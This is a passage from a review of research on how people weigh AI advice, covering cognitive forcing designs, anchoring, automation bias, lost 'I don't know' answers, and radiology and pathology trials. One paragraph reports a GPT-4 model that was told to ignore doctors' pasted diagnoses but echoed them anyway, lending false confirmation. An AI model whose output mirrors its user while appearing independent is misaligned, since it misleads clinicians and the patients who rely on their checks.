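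Hiding the rating also made people less accurate when the rating was correct. In the two cases where it was, 63.2% of the people who saw the rating first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged unaided.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers preregistered the experiment and made the right verdict obvious by removing the ambiguous statements. Wrong advice still pulled judgments about 10 points towards it. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged alone put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, and people who had seen the wrong rating put it at 28.2. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. This time, seeing correct advice first gave no significant advantage.

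The two groups' final verdicts were again similar. In the three cases with wrong advice, 31.3% of the people who had judged first got every verdict right after seeing the ratings, compared with 29.5% of those who had not. This is less encouraging than the age-guessing experiments, where people who had already guessed resisted absurd suggestions better.

So the human-first order produced a better first answer, which people then partly gave up. An organisation benefits only if it uses that first answer. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first, the AI should then give a second opinion that flags possible mistakes, and a human auditor or committee should settle disagreements. This takes a second person's time only when the two answers differ.

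### Answer first, wait, or ask

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. The technique came from medicine, where doctors had used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgments. The researchers suspected that people rarely examine each AI suggestion, and instead form a general impression of how good the system is and follow that. If so, adding an explanation to each suggestion does little, because people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

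They showed 199 people photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something low in carbohydrate and similar in flavour. A simulated AI, which picked out the right ingredient in 75% of meals, gave its suggestion in one of three forcing designs:

- Participants chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their choice.
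- Participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- The suggestion stayed hidden unless participants clicked a button to see it.

The researchers compared these with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, and with no AI. The table gives the results for finding the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
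|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI still did much better on those meals, and forcing did not significantly improve accuracy overall. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures in the table imply that accuracy on the rest was about 72% with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. That 5-point loss on three quarters of the meals roughly cancels the 19-point gain on the others.

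The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. However, each participant used only two of the nine designs in the full experiment, so fewer than fifty people tried each one. A moderate advantage or disadvantage from requiring people to answer first could have gone undetected.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Correlations across participants give stronger evidence of a trade-off, since people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with one that lets more errors through.

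Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys mental effort. Forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57% among people high in this trait, while the fall from 50% to 37% among people low in it was not statistically significant. The researchers worry that forcing mainly helps people who already do well. Their data only partly support this. When participants only had to find the ingredient, the share who answered correctly despite wrong advice rose by similar amounts in the two groups (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The groups differed clearly only on the complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement. The participants who disliked the forcing designs were those who enjoy mental effort.

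### Prompts and summaries from language models

The simulated AI in the meal experiment named an ingredient, but a language model can produce a whole plan and a finished draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on such output with 214 people in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error such as a missing step. One group then had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

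People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who answered the "what if" question. The control group fell between them and didn't differ significantly from either, so the experiment gives no firm evidence that either exercise is better than none. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so their opinion of a design was again a poor guide to its effect.

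This experiment extends the idea of cognitive forcing but doesn't replicate the meal experiment, because everyone saw the complete plan and draft before any prompt appeared. That may be why the results were weaker, though the groups of 45 to 60 people may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Asking people to reflect on an answer they can already see is easier to build into a product than hiding the answer, but possibly less effective.

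For *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which 278 people rated a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and a pack of bin bags from their descriptions. Half then read a language model's summary of customer reviews followed by some actual reviews, and half read the reviews first. The researchers had edited real Amazon summaries to create a positive and a negative version for each product, and they varied which one people saw.

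The summary moved people's attitudes towards what was being reviewed by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had changed their attitudes.

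Rating a dog leash has no correct answer, so it is closer to a judgment call than most tasks in this literature. The result also suggests that recording a first answer is not enough, because every participant had already rated the product before the summary appeared. Reading the customers' own words seems to have mattered more. The equivalent for the manager with the scratched sofa would be to open the customer's email before the agent's summary, which takes a minute and doesn't require her to commit to a figure.

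### More time where the machine is likely to be wrong

Making people think through every decision themselves takes a lot of time and effort, so a system might do this only when its own answer is doubtful. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested this idea by varying how much time people had to decide. Participants used facts such as past failures and absences to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class, with a statistical model's prediction on the screen.

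The first experiment, with 47 people, measured the effect of extra time. The researchers reversed eight of the model's correct predictions and gave participants 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. On the reversed predictions, people disagreed with the model 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The estimated effect was very uncertain, and its statistical interval only just excluded zero.

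The second experiment had 479 participants. The researchers trained the model without three useful facts that participants could see, such as weekly study hours, so that people could add information it lacked. Some participants had 25 seconds per student when the model's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and some of them also saw that confidence labelled "low" or "high". Other groups had the same time for every student, had times assigned at random, or worked without the model.

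Extra time alone made little difference. When the model was wrong and unsure, people who had more time but no label were right in 37.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% and 36.4% in the groups whose time did not depend on confidence. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when people had both the extra time and the label. Nobody had the label without the extra time, so the label may have caused most of that increase. People without the model were right in 61.8% of these cases.

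Overall accuracy was similar in all five groups, ranging from 61.0% to 61.9%, possibly because people who had more time without an explanation became warier of the model in general. They agreed with its confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random times.

A simplified version of the researchers' formula shows why general wariness doesn't help. Let $c$ be the share of cases in which the machine is right, $a_r$ the rate at which people agree with it when it is right, and $a_w$ the rate at which they agree when it is wrong. With only two possible answers,

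$$\text{accuracy} = c\,a_r + (1-c)(1-a_w)$$

Suppose a new interface makes people agree with the machine 10 percentage points less often, whether it is right or wrong. If the machine is right 60% of the time, people lose 6 points of accuracy on its correct answers and gain 4 on its mistakes, a net loss of 2. If it is right 85% of the time, the net loss is 7 points. An interface improves accuracy only if it makes people more selective about when they agree, and they have to be even more selective when the machine is more accurate.

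### Was it anchoring at all?

Rastogi and colleagues describe the influence of the model's prediction on participants as anchoring bias. Collins objects that the participants had good reason to follow the prediction. The researchers had told them that the model was right 85% of the time and had chosen training examples to match, although its real accuracy in the second experiment was about 60%. He argues that following a source described as 85% accurate is sensible, not biased, even if the experimenter misstated its accuracy.

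Participants without the machine's help were right about 62% of the time. Suppose one of them expects a student to fail and the machine predicts a pass. If the machine is right 85% of the time, as participants had been told, and the two make unrelated mistakes, it will be right in about 78% of such disagreements, so deferring to it was sensible. But its real accuracy was 60%, which means it would be right in only about 48% of them, no better than a coin flip.

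Collins also points out that researchers can't tell how someone reached an answer from whether it disagrees with the machine's. A person who starts from the prediction and adjusts it produces the same data as one who accepts it unless something looks clearly wrong. Extra time would help both, so the finding that people override more of the machine's mistakes in 25 seconds than in 10 doesn't show which method they used.

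His broader claim, that people usually give machines too little weight, is harder to accept as a general rule. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Either too little trust in a good machine or too much trust in a poor one would produce that result. He gives more direct evidence from a forecasting experiment whose data he reanalysed. People who chose to use a model and could change ten of its forecasts made its predictions worse on average.

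*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) offers a fairer standard, in which people rely on advice appropriately if they follow it when it helps and reject it when it doesn't. An experiment that reports only what happened when the machine was wrong therefore leaves out whether people followed its advice when it was right. Still, an organisation that keeps a person in the process to catch rare, serious mistakes might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy on ordinary cases.

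Collins's objection is weaker against the courtroom experiments. Nobody told the participants how accurate the system was, and in the second experiment, five clear witness statements contradicted the system's wrong ratings. The objection is also hard to apply to judgment calls, where an accuracy of 85% has no meaning.

### The loss of "I don't know"

In most of these experiments, participants had to give an answer. Someone making a reserved judgment can often say instead that the information isn't good enough to decide. For example, the shop manager might be unable to tell whether the driver or the customer scratched the sofa, and send someone to look.

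*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to decline to answer a question. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained mostly on text is likely to invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model the question, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In the later experiments, they saw a recorded wrong answer from that model. The table shows how often people declined to answer when they earned nothing extra for accuracy.

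| Study | Participants | How the advice appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | On request, recorded | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | On request, recorded | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 843 | On request, recorded | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | 853 | Automatically, recorded | 35% | 1% |

The interface may have caused the low figure without AI in Study 2. Participants rated their confidence after every question, and the researchers suspect that this encouraged them to guess.

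Accuracy also fell. Across Studies 2 to 4, people without AI or payment for accuracy answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. About two thirds of the answers that people would have got right alone were lost, so the advice did more than replace "I don't know" with wrong answers. Average confidence, measured only in Study 2, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

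Advice on request had almost the same effect as advice that appeared automatically, probably because participants nearly always requested it. When they were not paid for accuracy, they requested advice on an average of 5.44 of the six questions in Study 2 and 5.27 in Study 3.

Studies 2 to 4 also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Payment helped a little. In Study 3, which showed a reminder of the stakes with every question, paid participants requested advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for unpaid participants. Among those with AI, payment raised accuracy from 11% to 16% and the share of questions declined from 2% to 8%. But paid participants without AI declined 41% of the time and were right 27% of the time. Under this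 payment rule, they lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions, while paid participants with AI lost about 36.

Payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers by similar amounts with and without AI. The researchers had expected AI to weaken this effect. The result suggests that people can still hold back when they have a reason to, although the 10-cent payment was a small incentive.

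Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro argue that because the advice was wrong, following it can't count as sensible delegation. Collins's objection applies here too, because participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model, and asking an AI about films is usually a good idea. When the researchers put the same six questions to three newer models in July 2026, the models answered most of the questions correctly. So although the experiments show how much harm wrong advice can do when people have no warning, they don't establish that people were foolish to take it. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually right.

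When a judgment is reserved for a person, showing the machine's answer could do harm even if the model is very good. A question about a film has a correct answer, but a manager who lacks the facts may be right to refuse to decide. If seeing a plausible figure makes the manager less likely to refuse, the organisation loses a warning that the case needs more work.

### Choosing between a first answer, a delay and a button

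Requiring people to answer first records what they thought alone, but its effect on the final decision is less certain. The courtroom participants gave up much of their early advantage, and the meal experiment found no clear difference between answering first and the other designs. Answering first can also lead people to discount good advice, and research reviewed in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that people who overestimate their own ability follow an accurate AI too little. The case for requiring a first answer is therefore strongest when someone will compare it with the machine's, and weakest when the machine is much better than the person and only the final answer counts.

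A delay requires less effort from the person, but it doesn't guarantee any thought, since someone can spend a 30-second wait reading their messages. For a manager with fifty complaints a day, those waits add up to 25 minutes, and users may not value them. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users didn't value AI answers detectably more after a longer wait, and that long waits made them less likely to keep asking. In Rastogi's experiment, extra time helped only when a label explained it. A short message such as "the delivery record is incomplete, please check the date" would probably be more useful than an unexplained spinning wheel.

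Advice on request is the least burdensome of the three designs, but its effectiveness depends most on the task. The button seems to have worked about as well as the other forcing designs in the meal experiment, where participants could look at the plate and make a reasonable attempt. It gave almost no protection in the film experiments, where most people had no answer of their own and a guess was one click away. A button might therefore be better suited to a manager who knows her customers than to a new employee on a busy shift, who most needs the protection.

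### Why experts may behave differently

Online participants have little to lose and no reputation to protect. They are also new to the machine, and its advice was wrong far more often than that of most systems in actual use. It was wrong for a quarter of the meals, a third of the criminal cases and nearly all the film questions. A professional who has seen a system be right two hundred times in a row may check it less carefully than these participants did.

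Experts can often see that a suggestion doesn't fit the evidence, but in one study expertise only slightly reduced the errors people made when the AI was wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5% of the time. Both groups made more mistakes than people who had no AI suggestion.

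Experts also face questions that a quiz leaves out, such as which facts to collect and whether the case needs a decision. The farm analysts had no mistake to notice, so a design that helps people reject a wrong ingredient might not have helped them. Medical diagnosis is a better test of expertise, because clinicians who record their own reading before seeing the AI's have years of training, and the question usually has a correct answer.

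## Medical diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's reading

Software can read the same X-rays and other scans as radiologists, and the same tissue images as pathologists. In a *second-reader*, or human-first, design, the clinician records a finding before seeing the software's. In a *concurrent* design, the software's findings are on the screen from the start.

When software serves as a second reader, the clinician forms an independent opinion first but then has to reopen a finished case. Concurrent reading avoids that step, but the clinician never sees the image without the software's opinion. The clinician makes the diagnosis in both designs, so it remains a reserved judgment.

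### Nineteen radiologists and forty dogs

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of the two designs with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside any that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles immediately. The other eight marked their own findings first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's and could revise. The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the right answer.

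The two groups' final answers matched the AI's on 91% and 89% of findings. However, the AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would also have matched it on 89%. The table's comparisons are more informative. Its two accuracy rows cover only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree.

| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first answer |
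|---|---|---|
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Would ask a colleague about a finding that the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Called the AI's advice useful | 36% of images | 17% of images |

Answering first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy hardly differed (91% and 90%), and the trial was too small to detect a difference that small.

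The triangles allow a cleaner test of anchoring, because scores of 59% and 60% contain almost the same information but only 60% produces a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's reading from the start marked 20% of the findings that scored just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing it marked 25% and 40%. The triangle seems to have influenced both groups, especially the radiologists who saw the AI's reading from the start.

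The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. Even where the AI disagreed, they changed about 5%. The courtroom participants in Agudo's experiments, by contrast, gave up much of their early advantage. Keeping their first answers protected the radiologists from the AI's mistakes, but it also meant ignoring a system that was more accurate than they were on most measures. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a completed analysis takes effort. The radiologists who answered first also felt that the AI slowed them down, although they took no longer.

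They were also less willing to consult a colleague, which is more worrying. The gap was wider for critical findings that the radiologist had marked and the AI had not (22% against 9%). Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so these estimates are very uncertain. But if people who have committed to a judgment are less inclined to ask for help, a clinic that wants a colleague to settle disagreements should probably refer those cases automatically.

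Radiologists who saw the AI's reading from the start were more likely to say that it had increased their confidence. But on average, each group gave the findings it marked nearly the same probability ratings.

Every answer on the form defaulted to "no" with a likelihood of 0%, so even the human-first group started from a prefilled answer, though not one supplied by the AI. Radiologists left about three quarters of the likelihoods at 0%, and the researchers couldn't tell whether 0% was their actual judgment.

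Nineteen people are too few to settle which order is better, and the researchers used a lenient significance cut-off of 0.1. The radiologists also had only one image per animal, no case history, and no real patient to treat. In a later breakdown of the results, the order made little difference to critical findings. Radiologists marked 67% of the critical findings flagged by the AI when they saw its reading from the start, and 65% when they answered first. For the other findings it flagged, the shares were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder when an animal's life could depend on the answer.

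### When the second opinion comes from a language model

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of whether doctors should see the AI's analysis before or after making their own diagnosis, using written cases instead of images. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six cases with a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to make its own analysis of each case, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticise both. Twenty-seven doctors saw its analysis first. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary sources such as Google or medical databases, and then had to revise or keep their answers after seeing the analysis.

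Doctors who saw the AI's reading first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after seeing the AI's reading. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance, since the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's reading first scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first showed no sign of improving the final decision and may have made it slightly worse.

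These doctors were much more willing to revise their judgments than the radiologists had been. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The form of the advice may explain the difference, since a red triangle gives no reasons, whereas the language model commented on each of the doctor's own diagnoses. The doctors had also volunteered for a study of AI, and almost all were already open to using it.

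Having doctors answer first unexpectedly influenced the AI's diagnoses. Doctors in that group pasted their answers into the conversation along with the case, and the model was instructed to ignore those answers while forming its own view. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same problem.

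A doctor might take an AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI has partly repeated the doctor's own answer. A fairly simple remedy is for the software to give the model only the case, save its answer, and reveal that answer once the doctor has committed to one. Imaging software already makes its predictions from the image alone.

### How often wrong advice overturns a right answer

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

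The drop combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. To separate the two, researchers need to know what each person would have answered without advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, first estimated without AI what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the same experts estimated the percentages again with an AI's prediction on the screen. The predictions came from a real detection model that was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

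Overall, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But the researchers also counted how often an estimate crossed 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched from the correct side of that line to the wrong side, matching the AI, which is the 7% rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues report. In 29 others, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

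The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The chance that a correct expert will yield to a wrong AI must therefore be higher. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a trial of AI for lung pathology, illustrates the difference. Of 5,264 assisted readings, 9.1% changed from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. Twelve readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong and such harm was possible. A hospital would therefore learn little about its doctors' vigilance from the overall rate, which can be low because the AI is seldom wrong.

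Some of the 38 reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 27% might estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice. Nobody in the study did the second round unaided, so the results combine the AI's effect with ordinary inconsistency and practice.

### What the anchoring model measures

To estimate how far the AI's number pulled the experts, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 560 pairs of estimates. Leaving out a constant and an adjustment for each expert, it is

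$$\text{assisted estimate} = 0.55 \times \text{first estimate} + 0.44 \times \text{AI prediction}$$

If the AI's prediction rises by 20 points and the expert's first estimate stays the same, the model implies that the assisted estimate rises by about 9 points. For a sample near the 25% threshold, that increase could change whether the laboratory runs the test.

The researchers call this a moderate anchoring effect. Collins's objection to that label applies here too, because a weight near one half is roughly what a sensible person would give an adviser of similar skill. The experts also looked at the image again. If that brought them closer to the truth, and the AI was often close to the truth, some of the improvement would appear in the model as the AI's influence. The best evidence of a problem is that the AI's prediction still pulled experts toward it, though less strongly, when it was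 further from the truth than the expert's first estimate.

For half of the images, a countdown gave the experts ten seconds. They gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. There were 19 reversals out of 280 in each condition, but the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points with the countdown. With so few reversals, that increase is only suggestive. The countdown also differs from the usual pressure in a pathology department, where experts have many samples to get through but can still spend longer on a hard one.

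More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignored the prediction) to 1 (adopted it), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in the study's four bands of experience, a difference of about 0.18 between experts with less than five years and those with more than fifteen. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on it slightly less, and those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more. Experience thus seems to give some protection from bad advice, but relying less on the AI also leads people to pass up good advice.

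### Showing the evidence and training the doctors

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2023 randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that used written patient cases. Systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations of what the AI based its answer on did not remove the effect.

A visual explanation typically highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. It can show a doctor that the AI relied on the lower left lung, but not whether it interpreted that area correctly. To catch a bias, the doctor would have to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant and discount the prediction. If the area looks plausible, the explanation may make a wrong prediction more convincing. Umerenkov and colleagues, also cited in *AI Consilium*, found that explanations increased doctors' agreement with the diagnoses they saw,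 even though the explanations contained errors.

Training doctors to be sceptical is another option. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, studied 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, if they chose. One group could see only error-free suggestions. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions available to the other group. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT and that the doctors exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

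Training and a free choice were not enough to protect these doctors. The study does not show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. The errors were also deliberate and probably more frequent than a doctor would meet in a normal week.

Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, compared specialists' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the visit with notes on patients who hadn't. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't rule out influence on individual cases, since the overall pattern would stay the same if a few doctors changed their diagnoses in different directions.

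### Too little weight on the AI, and the same evidence twice

The main danger described so far is that clinicians follow the AI too readily. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a different problem in a much larger experiment. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. Each reading came with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI had seen only X-rays. Five experienced chest specialists set the standard for correct answers.

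The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy. The AI's predictions made their answers better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was uncertain.

Someone who uses information correctly should not do worse on average when given more of it. Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. The first, which they call *automation neglect*, is giving the AI's prediction too little weight. The second is treating the prediction as independent of what the radiologist has already seen, when both come from the same X-ray.

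An example with invented numbers shows how the two mistakes combine. Suppose 20% of patients like this one have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. The AI then flags pneumonia, and its flags are also four times as common in patients who have it. What the radiologist should now believe depends on why the AI flagged the image:

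- If it found separate evidence, the odds rise by another factor of four, to 4 to 1. The right answer is 80%.
- If it flags every image that has this shadow and no others, the flag adds nothing. The right answer is still 50%.

A radiologist who always treats the flag as separate evidence will say 80% in both cases, and in the second will have counted the shadow twice. The radiologists in the experiment did treat the AI's evidence as separate, but they gave it only about a quarter of its proper weight. In the model that best fits their answers, again leaving out a constant,

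$$\log(\text{final odds}) = 0.26 \times \log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence}) + 0.87 \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

In the example, the strength of the AI's evidence is 4 and the radiologist's own odds are 1, so the final odds are $4^{0.26} \approx 1.43$, or a probability of about 59%. That is 21 percentage points too low if the AI found something new and 9 percentage points too high if it didn't.

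Treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence can even move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives this patient a 30% chance of pneumonia. That is above the usual 20%, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence becomes more worried. But if the AI normally gives patients with such a shadow 60%, the radiologist should become less worried, because a score of 30% is a reason to doubt the shadow. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the two ways of reading the AI's prediction pointed in opposite directions in 21.5% of assessments, and in those the AI's help made the radiologists less accurate. It made them more accurate in about a quarter of assessments and slightly less accurate in the remaining assessments. Weighted by how common each kind of assessment was, the gains and losses cancel almost exactly.

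Having the radiologist read the image first wouldn't correct this mistake. The AI wouldn't influence that first opinion, but both readings rely on the same image, so the radiologist could still count the shadow twice on seeing that they agree. Showing what the AI's prediction adds to the radiologist's own reading might help more, although Agarwal and colleagues didn't test such a display.

Their result is also more consistent with the mammogram experiment than it first appears. A person who adjusts their judgment modestly towards every prediction will benefit too little from the good ones and still do somewhat worse because of the bad ones.

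### Sending each case to a person or to the AI

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment, perhaps they shouldn't combine them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the X-rays among the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The AI makes its prediction first, and that determines which of the three decides the case. The researchers priced a radiologist's time at $10 per case and the AI's at nothing, and varied the cost they assigned to missing a disease.

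For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to about half. Most of those should go to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. The prediction helps radiologists most when the AI is confident, but in those cases the AI alone does better than a radiologist who sees its prediction. When the AI is uncertain, its prediction tends to mislead radiologists. They also took about 4% longer when they had the prediction.

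This recommendation depends on the mistakes the radiologists made. If they had combined the evidence correctly, most of the cases that needed a person would go to one who could see the AI's prediction. Better training or a better display could change the recommendation. Radiologists may also read images differently once they learn that they receive only the cases the AI is unsure about. The researchers leave that question open and caution that their conclusion may not hold for generative AI, which can discuss a case and give reasons.

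If cases are divided between doctors and the AI, no doctor would look at the image in half of the cases or more. Where the law reserves diagnosis for a doctor, the policy would remove the doctor's judgment from those cases. Someone must also decide how likely disease must be to justify follow-up. From the radiologists' recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed disease, which implies recommending follow-up once the probability of disease exceeds one third. Another doctor could defend a different threshold, since it depends on how one weighs a needless scan against a late diagnosis. If the AI decides alone, whoever sets its threshold makes that judgment for every patient.

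### Doctor and AI together, compared with either alone

In the meta-analysis Collins cites (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but usually worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower the AI's performance when the AI was better. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, and tasks that involved creating something went better.

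Language models are now often better at diagnosis than the doctors they assist, at least on written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors diagnosed such cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

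Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and their doctors did improve. They credit the way they set up the collaboration. That is plausible, but their doctors were also more used to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Some of the human-first group's gain may also come from having a second look at the case, because the researchers used that group's first answers as the baseline.

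Newer reviews also report mixed results. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using a model did not consistently do better than the model by itself. The three studies that measured time showed no overall saving, but the estimate was imprecise enough to be consistent with either a saving or a loss of four minutes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

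A comparison with the AI alone is fair only if the AI could do the job alone. The written cases came with the history, examination and test results already selected, whereas in a clinic someone has to collect them. Everett and colleagues point out that this format may favour the model. In Agarwal's experiment, too, the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Better collaboration could add a modest gain over the AI alone. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's unaided answer would have been more accurate than 86%.

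Models have improved considerably since GPT-4, so they probably score higher on such tests and leave doctors less to add on questions of fact. Someone still needs to examine the patient and ask what the patient would accept to avoid a missed cancer.

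## Text drafted by AI for a person to sign

A diagnosis is usually short enough for a doctor to compare with their own. A letter or message mixes several decisions with explanations and polite phrases, so the person who signs it can approve a decision without noticing it. Software that drafts clinicians' replies to patients is a well-studied example.

Many clinics have a patient portal, a secure website or app where patients can write to their doctor. With drafting software, a reply usually goes through these steps:

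1. The patient sends a message.
2. The software gives the message to a language model, often with extracts from the patient's record, and the model writes a reply.
3. The clinician opens the message and finds the draft with it.
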